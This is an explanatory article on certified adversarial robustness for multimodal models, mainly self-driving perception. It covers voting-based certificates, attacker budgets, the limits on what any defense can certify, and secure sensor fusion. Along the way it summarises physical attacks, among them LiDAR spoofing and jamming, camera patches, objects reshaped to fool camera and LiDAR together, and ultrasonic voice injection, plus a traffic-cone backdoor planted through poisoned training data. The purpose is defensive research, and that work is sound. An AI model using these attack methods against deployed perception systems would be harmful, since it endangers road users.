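# Certified robustness for multimodal models when some of the inputs are corrupted

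## What a robustness certificate promises

A machine-learning model has certified robustness when there is a mathematical proof that its output stays the same if an attacker changes its input by no more than a stated amount. Researchers first developed such proofs for models with a single kind of input, mostly image classifiers, and more recently for multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input.

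A multimodal model predicts from several input streams at once, such as camera images, depth measurements, audio and text. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a network that marks out the free road ahead of a car from a colour photograph and a depth image. The depth image comes from a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light. Each image has 375 by 1,242 pixels, and the network labels every pixel of the photograph as free space or not. The photograph and the depth image are separate streams, which many papers call "modalities". The pixels are their elements, the smallest units that an attacker could alter individually.

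An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective way to build these for neural networks, by using numerical optimization to search for the alteration. In the road example, an attacker who slightly alters both the photograph and the depth image can make the network mislabel stretches of road.

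The evidence is mixed on whether a second sensor protects against this by forcing the attacker to fool both. NIST cites papers in which multimodal models held up somewhat better, and others in which they failed once the attacker altered all the streams together. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that undermined a multimodal driving system through the camera alone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the problems the field has overlooked. The newest commercial systems are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled leading vision-language models with slightly altered images and attack techniques about a decade old.

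### Defenses that have held so far, and defenses with a proof

Most defenses against adversarial examples are empirical. Their designers attack the defended model with the best methods they know and report how often the attacks fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not find an adversarial example.

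New attacks have repeatedly broken uncertified defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Attack algorithms usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage, and seven of the nine defenses relied on disrupting it. The adversarial examples still existed, and the researchers developed techniques for finding them. NIST describes two similar exercises, one that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defenses.

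NIST counts adversarial training, an empirical defense in which developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, among the few approaches that have proved resilient. Even so, users usually cannot tell whether an untried attack would change a given prediction from such a model.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no alteration within a fixed budget changes the model's output. The designer sets the budget, for instance by allowing the attacker to alter up to 50 pixels of the photograph and 50 of the depth image. The proof holds however the attacker finds the alteration, so it also covers attack algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's whole architecture and all its parameters. If the attacker alters a 51st pixel in either image, the model may well still get the answer right, but the proof no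 longer applies.

One way to prove robustness is to trace the possible alterations through the network layer by layer. This works for small networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of a network's internal units), and that even approximate versions were not yet feasible on networks large enough for realistic photographs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still say that exact methods take a lot of time and memory and restrict both training and the choice of architecture. Voting, the technique behind most of the multimodal certificates, avoids this difficulty because its proof does not depend on the inside of the network.

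### Voting over partial copies

Suppose a stream has 100 elements and an attacker may alter any two of them. The voting model is a classifier that makes partial copies of the stream, each keeping five elements and blanking out the other 95. It makes one copy for every possible choice of five elements, runs a network called the base model on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Whichever two elements the attacker picks, 90.2% of the possible copies contain neither of them (95/100 × 94/99). The attack doesn't change those copies, so their labels stay the same. The attacker can influence only the remaining 9.8%. Suppose that 80% of the copies led to one label and 20% to another. In the worst case, the attack changes the vote to 70.2% to 29.8%, so no choice of two elements can change the winner. If the vote started at 55% to 45%, the same attacker might change it to 45.2% to 54.8%,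 so the vote can't certify the winning label.

The argument needs only the vote count and the share of copies that the attacker cannot reach, so it doesn't depend on how the base model works. The vote must be lopsided, however, which means that the base model must do well on inputs with most of their content missing. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, and the voting model still classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. For more than half of the test images, they also proved that altering up to eight pixels could not change the model's prediction. Developers have to train the base model on partial copies. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way predicted poorly on them.

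Even the toy example has 75,287,520 ways to keep five of 100 elements, so running the base model on every copy is impractical. The tester instead draws a random sample of copies and uses statistics to bound the true vote shares, so the certificate holds with a probability fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

### Stable, robust and accurate

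Wang and colleagues call a prediction certifiably stable when no attack within the budget can change it, and certifiably robust when it is also correct. For example, if a voting model mistakes a kerb for road with 95% of the votes, that wrong prediction may still be certifiably stable.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has attacked them. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and whose predictions can be proved stable against any attack within a given budget. Suppose a voting model classifies 850 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and the tester can prove 600 of the 1,000 predictions stable at some budget, 570 of them correct and 30 wrong. Clean accuracy is 85% and certified accuracy is 57%. The 280 correct but unproved predictions might or might not survive the worst attack, so the model's real accuracy under attack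 lies between 57% and 85%. The 30 stable wrong predictions stay wrong whatever the attacker does within the budget.

A model can be much harder to fool with known attacks than a tester can prove. For their digit classifier, Levine and Feizi certified the median image against changes to eight pixels, while the attack they tried needed to change a median of 31. Part of the gap may come from an overly conservative proof and part from a weak attack, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

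For a model that labels every pixel, the same definitions apply to each pixel. In the road example, certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose labels are both correct and certifiably stable, so a correct label that the tester cannot certify counts as an error.

A certified accuracy also applies only to a particular budget. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the budget limited the overall size of the change across the image. A budget of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps out of 255. The best voting model at a budget of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%, while the best at a budget of 3.0 had 12% and 44%. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if the budgets match, and a paper that quotes its best certified accuracy beside the clean accuracy of a differently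 tuned model makes its method look better than it is.

A voting model abstains, returning no label, when the two leading labels are too close in the sample to separate statistically. Levine and Feizi count an abstention as a failure when they compute accuracy. That is sensible for a system that has to act, such as a car that needs to know where the road is, because a missing answer may be nearly as bad as a wrong one. Larger samples make abstention rarer. Cohen and colleagues report that on ImageNet it fell from 12% of inputs with 100 copies each to 1% with 10,000 copies. They also point out that an attacker who stays within the certified budget cannot change the true majority, but can sometimes push the vote so near to a tie that the sampled version abstains most of the time.

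### What the proof covers in use

The proof covers only the voting model. The base model inside it remains as easy to fool as any other network, and the theorem assumes nothing about how it behaves on a particular altered input. A developer who certifies the voting model but then runs the base model once on the full input to save computing time has no guarantee. The clean accuracy that matters to a buyer is also that of the voting model, which is usually less accurate than the same network trained normally and used without voting.

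Testers compute certified accuracy from clean inputs with known labels. If future inputs resemble the test set and attackers then alter them within the budget, the model will classify at least this share correctly, apart from sampling error. Certified accuracy does not assess the individual inputs that a running system receives or identify which ones have been altered.

Certifying an input also does not reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an adversarial example can have a certificate too. An attacker who exceeds the budget can move an input so far into the wrong category that the wrong label wins by a large margin and passes certification. The limiting case that Cullen and colleagues give is a classifier that assigns every input the same label with 75% of the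 vote, so every input is certified even though most of the labels are wrong.

A certificate on an incoming input is still useful. If an attacker has replaced elements without exceeding the budget, the clean original lies within the budget of the altered version, so the certificate implies that the attack did not change the label. This conclusion depends on the operator's assumption about the attacker's limits, which the certificate does not verify. Cullen and colleagues argue that publishing certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look, and that only people with trusted access to the model should see them. They also object more broadly that the word "guarantee" encourages users to drop other precautions, but this is a criticism of how researchers present the results, not of the theorems.

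### From one stream to several

The voting idea began with randomized smoothing, which keeps each copy complete but adds random noise to every pixel. An earlier group had proved that the majority label over such copies is stable, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest budget that can be certified from the vote shares alone. Later in 2019, Levine and Feizi replaced the noise with deletion and called the method randomized ablation. It is suited to defending against an attacker who can change a few elements by any amount.

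Both methods dealt with one stream. In 2024 Wang and colleagues published MMCert, which samples each stream separately and so allows the attacker a separate budget for each. They call it the first certified defense for multimodal models, but whether it was depends on what counts as a defense. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, dated February 2024, had already presented a training procedure meant to raise the certified robustness of multimodal models. In 2026 Delattre, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of randomness in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, so that one certificate covers an attacker who swaps some words of a text and also makes small changes across an image. Their test case was a safety filter for pairs of text and image that are harmful only in combination.

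All of these certificates apply to models that return a single label or one label per pixel. Assistants that respond to an image in free text are harder to certify. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification is best suited to the individual perception components of such systems, and that certifying the whole process, from fusing the input streams to generating the answer, remains difficult.

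## Deciding what the attacker may corrupt

A certificate's budget is one part of its attacker model, which describes all the altered inputs the proof must cover. For a multimodal model, the designer has to decide which input streams the attacker can alter, how much of each, what the attacker can put there, and whether the attacker also influenced training.

### Whole streams or single elements

A stream budget lets the attacker replace any s of the model's M streams entirely, which fits the case of a hijacked sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker can jam a LiDAR with a laser that pulses much faster than the sensor's own. The sensor then receives several false returns for nearly every pulse it sends, and the scan becomes close to random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene.

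Under an element budget, the attacker may alter up to r_i of the n_i elements in stream i, and the designer sets a separate r_i for each stream. This fits a sticker, which changes only the pixels it covers, but even a modest sticker needs a large budget. The 50 pixels allowed in the road example would cover a sticker about seven pixels square, while a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels needs a budget of 2,500. The proof must also cover scattered changes that no sticker could produce, so the designer can certify fewer predictions than a proof for stickers alone might allow.

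Spoofed laser returns also fit an element budget, but the right number is hard to choose. In a spoofing attack, someone shines a laser at the LiDAR to create false points or erase real ones. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that an attacker could reliably fake 60 points, and noted that better equipment might raise that number. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues injected at least 1,000 points into the scan of a car driving at 60 km/h. A budget based on the 2019 figure would have been more than 16 times too small. The injection works only on older LiDARs with a predictable scan pattern. Erasing points is easier. Sato and colleagues removed over 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on all three commercial sensors they tested.

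### What the attacker can put there

The designer may assume that the attacker can set the altered elements to any value, or can change them only slightly. The first assumption suits stickers and spoofed returns, because the attacker has no need to be subtle. The second suits someone who edits an image file before uploading it and wants the edit to go unnoticed. Neither assumption covers every attack that the other allows. Faint noise over a whole photograph alters every pixel, which exceeds any useful limit on the number of altered elements, while a single black pixel on a white wall may exceed a limit on the size of the change.

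An attacker may also change the number of elements. Wang and colleagues distinguish modification, addition and deletion, and their theorem gives a separate condition for each. An image has a fixed number of pixels, so an attacker can only modify them. Text and audio can grow or shrink, and so can a LiDAR scan stored as a list of points, because spoofing adds and deletes points. If the software first converts the scan into a depth image, the same attack modifies pixels instead.

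Of these attacks, modification requires the largest lead to certify. In the earlier example, the stream has 100 elements, each partial copy keeps five, and the attacker's budget is two. If the attacker deletes two elements, 9.8% of the copies disappear. In the worst case they all voted for the leading label, so that label must be ahead by 9.8 percentage points. If the attacker adds two elements, every original copy survives, but the number of copies grows by 10.6% and all the new ones may vote for the runner-up, so the lead must be 10.6 points. If the attacker modifies two elements, 9.8% of the votes may move from the leader to the runner-up, so the lead must be 19.6 points.

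An injected phrase adds a few text tokens (words or pieces of words). In audio, an attacker can inject a spoken command without making an audible sound. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, explains that microphones designed for sound up to 20 kHz also respond to ultrasound and to laser light that carries a voice signal. An element budget can count the altered audio samples or text tokens. However, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, current certificates largely do not cover attacks on the behaviour of assistants that follow instructions.

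| Real attack | What it alters | Attacker model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed or hijacked sensor | All of one stream, any values | Stream budget |
| Sticker on a car or road | Adjoining pixels, any printable colour | Element budget, modification |
| Spoofed laser returns | Points in part of the scan, any distance | Element budget, addition and deletion |
| Command sent by ultrasound or laser | A stretch of audio samples | Element budget, modification |
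| Phrase inserted into a text | A few tokens, any words | Element budget, addition |
| Faint noise over an image file | Every pixel, slightly | Limit on the size of the change |
| Poisoned training data | The base model | None of the above |

### Which streams are exposed, and when

Some studies let the attacker corrupt only one stream at a time. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the attacker alter either the camera image or the radar reading, so one can see how damage to each spreads through the fusion. Other work assumes in advance that one source can be trusted. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) report that earlier methods for detecting false data in networks of cars require each car to trust its own sensors completely. They consider this assumption justified only if the attacker is in the network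 and never on a vehicle, and they treat the set of compromised participants as unknown.

The attacker may also have interfered before the model went into use. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. In 41 of them the attacker altered the sensor input, and in a few the attacker poisoned the training data. In one of those few, the attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training, so that traffic cones by the road disrupted lane detection.

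A voting certificate remains valid for a poisoned base model, because the proof makes no assumption about how that model behaves. A backdoor trigger that fits within the budget therefore cannot change a certified label. However, poisoning can train the base model to give wrong answers, which then win the vote by a wide margin and pass certification. The trigger may also be an object far larger than the budget, which the certificate doesn't cover. The operator also has to measure certified accuracy on the poisoned model itself, because figures from a clean copy don't carry over.

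### Attacks through one sensor

The camera-only attack that Wang and colleagues cite comes from *Fusion is Not Enough* by Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023). They chose the camera because it is cheap to attack, although it matters less than LiDAR for locating objects in three dimensions. They searched by computer for patterns that would make objects vanish from the output of six models that fuse camera and LiDAR.

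A patch on the road worked against two of the six fusion models. For one of them, mean average precision, a standard object-detection score, fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The other four hardly changed. When the patch was on the target object, every model was vulnerable, and their average confidence in detecting the object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Cheng and colleagues then photographed a real street scene with a physical patch and put the pictures into 30 recorded frames, keeping the original LiDAR data. The confidence for pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data still showed the pedestrians but did not make up for the corrupted image.

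LiDAR-only attacks succeed too. Li and colleagues describe one that compromised all eight perception algorithms it targeted, some of which also used a camera. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, the attacker kept the false points consistent with the camera image, so the fusion model had no contradiction to detect. Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. With the spoofer running, the vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it.

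These results support a stream budget of at least one for cars. They also show that the corruption often reaches only part of a stream, so a stream budget allows the attacker more corruption than a sticker or a narrow laser beam causes.

### One object, several sensors

A stream budget smaller than M assumes that some streams remain clean. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out to break this assumption. A sticker changes an object's colour but barely affects LiDAR, and no one had shown that a laser could fool camera perception. They therefore changed the object's shape, which alters both the photograph and the laser returns. Their program started from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until the fused system stopped detecting it. The altered cone looks slightly worn or broken.

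Cao and colleagues tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu Apollo. The objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The physical evidence is more limited. A 3D-printed object evaded detection by a real vehicle-mounted LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames, but the test with both sensors used a miniature scene and succeeded 85% to 90% of the time. The attack also assumes full knowledge of the fusion algorithm, which certified defenses already assume the attacker has.

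Adding radar does not restore the assumption. *Navigating Threats* describes a single object that combines a smooth metal surface to deflect radar, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective material for LiDAR. Khan and colleagues simulated an infrared laser aimed at the camera together with LiDAR spoofing, and produced convincing phantom objects. Few of the 48 studies in their review attack sensor fusion, and most rely on recorded data or simulation, so there is little evidence on how often such attacks would work on the road.

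An object of this kind corrupts every stream, so no stream budget below M covers it. But in each stream it changes only the elements that belong to the object. Element budgets for all the streams at once, as in MMCert, therefore describe it better if they are large enough for the object's size in the image.

### The limit on every defense

Some budgets are impossible to certify, no matter how the model is built. Suppose two clean inputs, x and y, belong to different classes but agree on all except 2s of their M streams. We can split those 2s streams into two groups of s, A and B, and build a hybrid input h that has x's content in group A, y's content in group B, and the shared content everywhere else.

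The hybrid h differs from x only in group B and from y only in group A, so an attacker with a stream budget of s can turn either input into h. If the model were certifiably robust on both inputs, it would have to give h both the class of x and the class of y. It returns only one label for h, so at least one of the two inputs has no valid certificate of robustness. The argument does not depend on the network, its training or its computing power, so it applies to every defense.

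Suppose there are two streams (M = 2) and the attacker may corrupt one of them (s = 1). Then 2s equals M, and two clean inputs x and y can differ in both streams yet be corrupted into the same hybrid input. Let x be a photograph and a LiDAR scan of a clear road, and y a photograph and a scan of a road with a lorry across it. The hybrid combines the photograph from x with the scan from y. It could come from a clear road with a spoofed LiDAR or from a blocked road with a hijacked camera, and no algorithm can tell which from the input alone.

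The same construction works for any pair of two-stream inputs, so all inputs with certifiably stable labels must share one label. If 600 of 1,000 test scenes show a clear road and 400 show a blocked one, certified accuracy against an attacker who can corrupt one stream can't exceed 60%, which a model that always answers "clear" already achieves. For a model that labels every pixel, the limit applies to each pixel position separately.

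With more streams, a certificate is possible, but only if the class can still be determined after removing any 2s of them, where s is the number of streams the attacker may corrupt. With three streams and s = 1, each stream alone must be enough to determine the class. With five streams, any three must be enough when s = 1, and any one when s = 2. This condition is also sufficient in principle. The defender can look for a clean input that differs from the possibly corrupted one in at most s streams and return its class. Any two such clean inputs differ in at most 2s streams, so under the condition they have the same class. Listing all the clean inputs is impossible, so practical defenses vote over subsets of the streams instead.

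Many tasks fail the condition. In the safety filter of Delattre and colleagues, for example, neither the text nor the image is enough to determine the class by itself. If the attacker can corrupt one stream, adding a third would not help unless each of the three were enough alone.

Tests with random corruption can understate what an attacker could do. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces whole streams of video, audio and text with content from other, randomly chosen examples. When two of the three streams were replaced, human annotators judged that declining to answer was appropriate in at most 4% of cases, because the remaining stream usually sufficed. But the two false streams were drawn independently, whereas an attacker would make them agree. If an attacker may corrupt two of the three streams, no certificate can cover inputs of different classes.

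The same argument applies to element budgets. Suppose two scenes differ only in a distant pedestrian, who covers 80 pixels of the photograph and 80 of the depth image. With a budget of 40 pixels in each stream, an attacker can turn either scene into the same half-erased pedestrian, so no model can be certified correct on both. The size of the smallest object that matters therefore sets an upper limit on the budget, while real attacks set a lower limit.

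### When the exposed stream is known

The hybrid argument works only if the attacker might have corrupted either group of streams. If the designer knows that only the camera is exposed, an attacker can still turn y into the hybrid by changing the photograph, but cannot turn x into it, because that requires changing the LiDAR scan. The designer can then use a model that runs on LiDAR alone. Its label doesn't depend on the photograph, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy without any voting.

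Ignoring the exposed stream can reduce accuracy only slightly. Cheng and colleagues note that LiDAR-only models detect objects in three dimensions considerably better than camera-only models, so a model that ignores the camera loses the benefit of fusion but keeps the stronger sensor. Ignoring the exposed stream is also the best policy in the worst case, since the attacker can always blank it. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, proved the equivalent for physical measurements, showing that even a defender who knows which sensors the attacker controls cannot guarantee a better estimate than the remaining sensors provide.

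Cao and colleagues describe the usual argument for fusion, which is that as long as one source is clean, some algorithm could rely on it to detect or prevent the attack. With two sources, an algorithm can guarantee prevention only if the defender already knows which one is clean. Evidence from driving does not show which sensor to trust, because attackers have succeeded through the camera alone and through LiDAR alone. A designer who trusts the LiDAR can fully certify the system against stickers that fool the camera, but not against a roadside laser aimed at the LiDAR.

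Not knowing which stream the attacker can corrupt matters less if the attacker can make only small changes. For models that process each stream separately and add up the results, *SAGG* (2026) derives a safe size of change for each stream. A designer who doesn't know which stream is exposed can use the smallest of these sizes.

### Fewer than half the sensors

Control engineers reached the same limit earlier, for systems that estimate a physical quantity such as a position or speed. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) drew on error correction, which recovers a message after some of its symbols have changed in transmission. Mishra and colleagues later spelled out the connection between the two problems. Without noise, a system's state can be estimated exactly despite an attacker who controls k sensors if and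 only if the sensors left after removing any 2k still determine that state.

*Secure State Estimation* (2015) illustrates this with the same kind of hybrid. Five sensors observe a system, and the attacker controls two. Two possible states produce the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. If sensors 2 and 3 match one state while 4 and 5 match the other, the attacker could have corrupted either pair, so no algorithm can tell which state is the true one.

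When every sensor measures the same quantity, one uncorrupted reading is enough to determine it, and the condition is that the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, proved this for a car that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with several sensors, some of which may give false readings. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) sets the same condition for a much wider class of systems.

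Yang and Lv's algorithm doesn't require knowing which sensors are false or how noisy the honest ones are. For every subset of N − q sensors, it averages the readings and finds the one furthest from that average. It then returns the average of the subset in which this largest gap is smallest.

Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, honest readings are within 0.2 metres of it, and two of five sensors are false. The readings are 19.9, 20.0, 20.2, 35.0 and 35.1. Of the ten subsets of three, the one with all three honest readings averages 20.03 metres, and its readings are all within 0.17 metres of that average. Every other subset contains a reading more than nine metres from its average, so the algorithm returns 20.03 metres.

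A smarter attacker would report 20.3 and 20.4. The readings 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 then form the tightest subset, and the algorithm returns 20.3 even though two of the three are false. The error is 0.3 metres, and Yang and Lv proved that it never exceeds three times the noise bound, a limit of 0.6 metres here.

In the honest subset, the average and every reading lie within the noise bound of the truth, so the largest gap between a reading and the average is at most twice that bound. The chosen subset's largest gap is no larger. Since the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors, any subset of N − q readings contains at least one honest reading. The honest reading in the chosen subset therefore lies within the noise bound of the truth and within twice the noise bound of the chosen average.

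A classifier's label is either right or wrong, with no equivalent of a small error. A classifier also cannot average a photograph with a LiDAR scan, so it first has to turn each stream into a prediction. The guarantee then depends on how often those predictions are correct.

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than recovering the correct state. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) shows that a system can detect an attack on q sensors if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any q are removed. To recover the state, the same must hold after any 2q are removed. A car with one camera and one LiDAR could therefore detect that they disagree and stop, if each of them alone shows whether the road is clear. However, an attacker can then stop the car at will by corrupting either one.

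*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports exact recovery of a system's state with more than half the sensors attacked, under extra conditions. Those conditions have to rule out readings that fit two states equally well, because no algorithm could tell which state is the true one.

Yang and Lv defend their assumption on physical grounds. A laser beam is narrow and may affect only one camera at a time, and a radio transmitter may reach only one radar. They suggest installing several radars, or several LiDARs at different wavelengths, and acknowledge that this redundancy may be costly. Their argument applies to an attacker who targets the sensors one by one, whereas an object that fools camera, LiDAR and radar together counts as an attack on all three.

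## Certifying against whole corrupted streams

Three published theorems, written for pixels, table columns and image regions, also hold when the units are whole streams, because their proofs depend only on which copies of the input an attack can affect. The strength of the resulting guarantees is easy to calculate, but nobody appears to have measured it on three or more real sensor streams.

### The ablation theorem

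In the earlier example the voting model kept five of 100 elements. It can just as well keep k of M streams and run the base model on every possible set of k. Levine and Feizi proved a limit on how far an attack can move such a vote. They stated it for an image in which the attacker alters a limited number of pixels. For an attacker who replaces at most s of M streams, the theorem is that no label's share of the votes can change by more than

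Δ = 1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k streams out of M. The fraction is the overlap, the share of copies that contain nothing the attacker altered, and Δ is the vote shift.

To prove it, let A be the set of streams that the attacker replaced. A copy that contains no stream from A is identical before and after the attack, so the base model gives it the same label. The attack can therefore change only the votes from copies that contain at least one stream from A, so a label's share of the votes can rise or fall by at most the share of such copies. If A has s streams, C(M − s, k) copies draw only on the other streams, which gives the formula. If A is smaller, the attack affects fewer copies and the bound is smaller.

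The leading label can lose at most Δ and any rival can gain at most Δ, so the vote margin shrinks by at most 2Δ. If the margin exceeds 2Δ, the label cannot change.

For images, Levine and Feizi have to estimate the vote shares from a random sample of copies. With streams, the tester can instead run the base model on every subset of the chosen size and count the votes, because ten streams have at most 252 subsets of any one size and five have at most ten. If the base model always gives the same answer to the same input, the certificate is exact, with no chance of being false, and the voting model abstains only on a true tie, if at all.

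The proof doesn't depend on how the software represents a missing stream, but accuracy does. An all-black image could mean a missing camera or a dark night. Levine and Feizi avoided this ambiguity for pixels by feeding the network each brightness value together with its inverse, so that a pair of zeros can only mean "missing". A designer can get the same effect for a stream by adding a flag that marks it as missing.

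### How many votes a label needs

| Streams (M) | Kept (k) | Copies | Δ, one corrupted (s = 1) | Votes needed | Δ, two corrupted (s = 2) | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | never certifies | 1.00 | never certifies |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | never certifies | 1.00 | never certifies |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | never certifies |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | never certifies | 1.00 | never certifies |
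| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | never certifies | 1.00 | never certifies |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 0.40 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 | 10 of 10 | 0.70 | never certifies |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.60 | never certifies | 0.90 | never certifies |

A margin can't exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if Δ is below 0.5, meaning the attack must reach fewer than half the copies. Each stream appears in k/M of the copies. With three streams, one corrupted stream appears in two of the three possible pairs, so the designer has to vote over single streams, and all three must agree. With five streams, a 4-to-1 vote over single streams survives one corrupted stream, because the corruption can change the vote to 3 to 2 at worst.

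Keeping two of five streams gives the base model more information than keeping one, but a single corrupted stream then appears in four of the ten possible pairs. It could turn a 9 to 1 vote into a 5 to 5 tie, so only a unanimous vote can be certified. Keeping three of five can never certify a prediction, because one corrupted stream appears in six of the ten possible subsets.

With two streams, certification fails for every k, as the impossibility argument implies, but a fixed tie-break can still protect one label. Suppose two single-stream models vote on whether the road is clear or blocked, and ties go to "blocked". If both models correctly answer "blocked", an attacker who corrupts one stream can only produce a tie, so the answer stays "blocked". Correct "clear" answers get no protection, because the same attack changes them to "blocked". For a car, "blocked" is the sensible label to protect.

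### Checking each corrupted set in turn

The 2Δ rule assumes that every vote the attack can reach was for the leading label. Often some of those votes were already for the rival, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. When there are few streams, a tester can account for this by checking each possible corrupted set separately. For each set, the tester checks that the leader's votes from the copies that avoid it outnumber the rival's votes from those copies plus all the copies that the attack reaches. There are five sets to check when one of five streams is corrupted, and 45 when two of ten are.

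With six streams, A to F, a vote over all 15 pairs might go 12 to 3. Each stream belongs to five pairs, so Δ is one third and the 2Δ rule requires a margin of more than ten votes. The margin here is nine. But if the three dissenting pairs are AB, CD and EF, each stream belongs to exactly one pair that already votes for the rival, so corrupting any one stream moves at most four votes. The original label still wins at least 8 to 7, so it is certified even though it fails the 2Δ rule. If the dissenting pairs were AB, AC and BC, an attacker could corrupt D and move five votes, and the rival would win 8 to 7.

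The check doesn't change any result in the table above, because it begins to help only with six streams. When single streams vote, the attacker can always pick streams that voted for the leader. When pairs of five streams vote, any dissenting pair leaves out a stream that the attacker can corrupt to force a tie.

A similar idea helps more when a model gives many answers at once. In *WIP*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2024) certified a model that lists all the objects in a photograph against a sticker placed anywhere in the image. In one photograph, the answers for a dog, a person and a bicycle each failed certification, but no single sticker position could change more than one of them, so at least two were guaranteed to stay the same. Counting this way raised certified precision and recall by about 4%.

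The same holds for a model that labels every pixel from several streams. Suppose that among 1,000 correctly labelled pixels, 60 could change only if the camera is corrupted, 50 only if the LiDAR is and 40 only if the radar is. Certifying each pixel separately guarantees 850 correct labels. But the attacker can corrupt only one stream, so at most 60 labels can change and at least 940 remain correct, though the proof doesn't establish in advance which ones.

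*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to software agents that act on data from several sources. An action is feasible if corrupting at most k sources could explain every source that disagrees with it, and the agent may proceed only if exactly one action is feasible. If one of two sources may be corrupted, the agent proceeds when they agree, because at least one of them is honest. This conclusion is stronger than a vote over sensors allows, but it depends on honest sources always being right, and an honest camera can be wrong in fog.

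### One model for each group of streams

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes feature partition aggregation, which divides the inputs into disjoint groups and trains a separate model on each. A corrupted input belongs to only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the leading label and the runner-up by at most two, so corrupting up to ⌊gap/2⌋ inputs cannot change the prediction. Here the gap is the difference in votes, less one if the runner-up would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down.

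With one model per stream, this is the same certificate as ablation with k = 1. A vote of 4 to 1 has a gap of three, so the prediction survives one corrupted stream, and with a vote of 5 to 0 it survives two. The designer may also group the streams, for example splitting five into groups of two, two and one. The models then receive more streams on average, but there are only three votes, and all three must agree for the prediction to survive one corrupted stream.

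Models may also share streams, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that computing the best certificate is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Systems with few streams avoid this problem because the tester can check every corrupted set.

**The run-off rule.** When there are more than two labels, votes for minor labels don't increase the leader's margin in a plain count. *Run-Off Election* (2023) introduced a second round to use these votes, in which each model votes for whichever of the first round's top two labels it scores higher. The rule was originally a defense against attacks that add or delete training examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adopted it.

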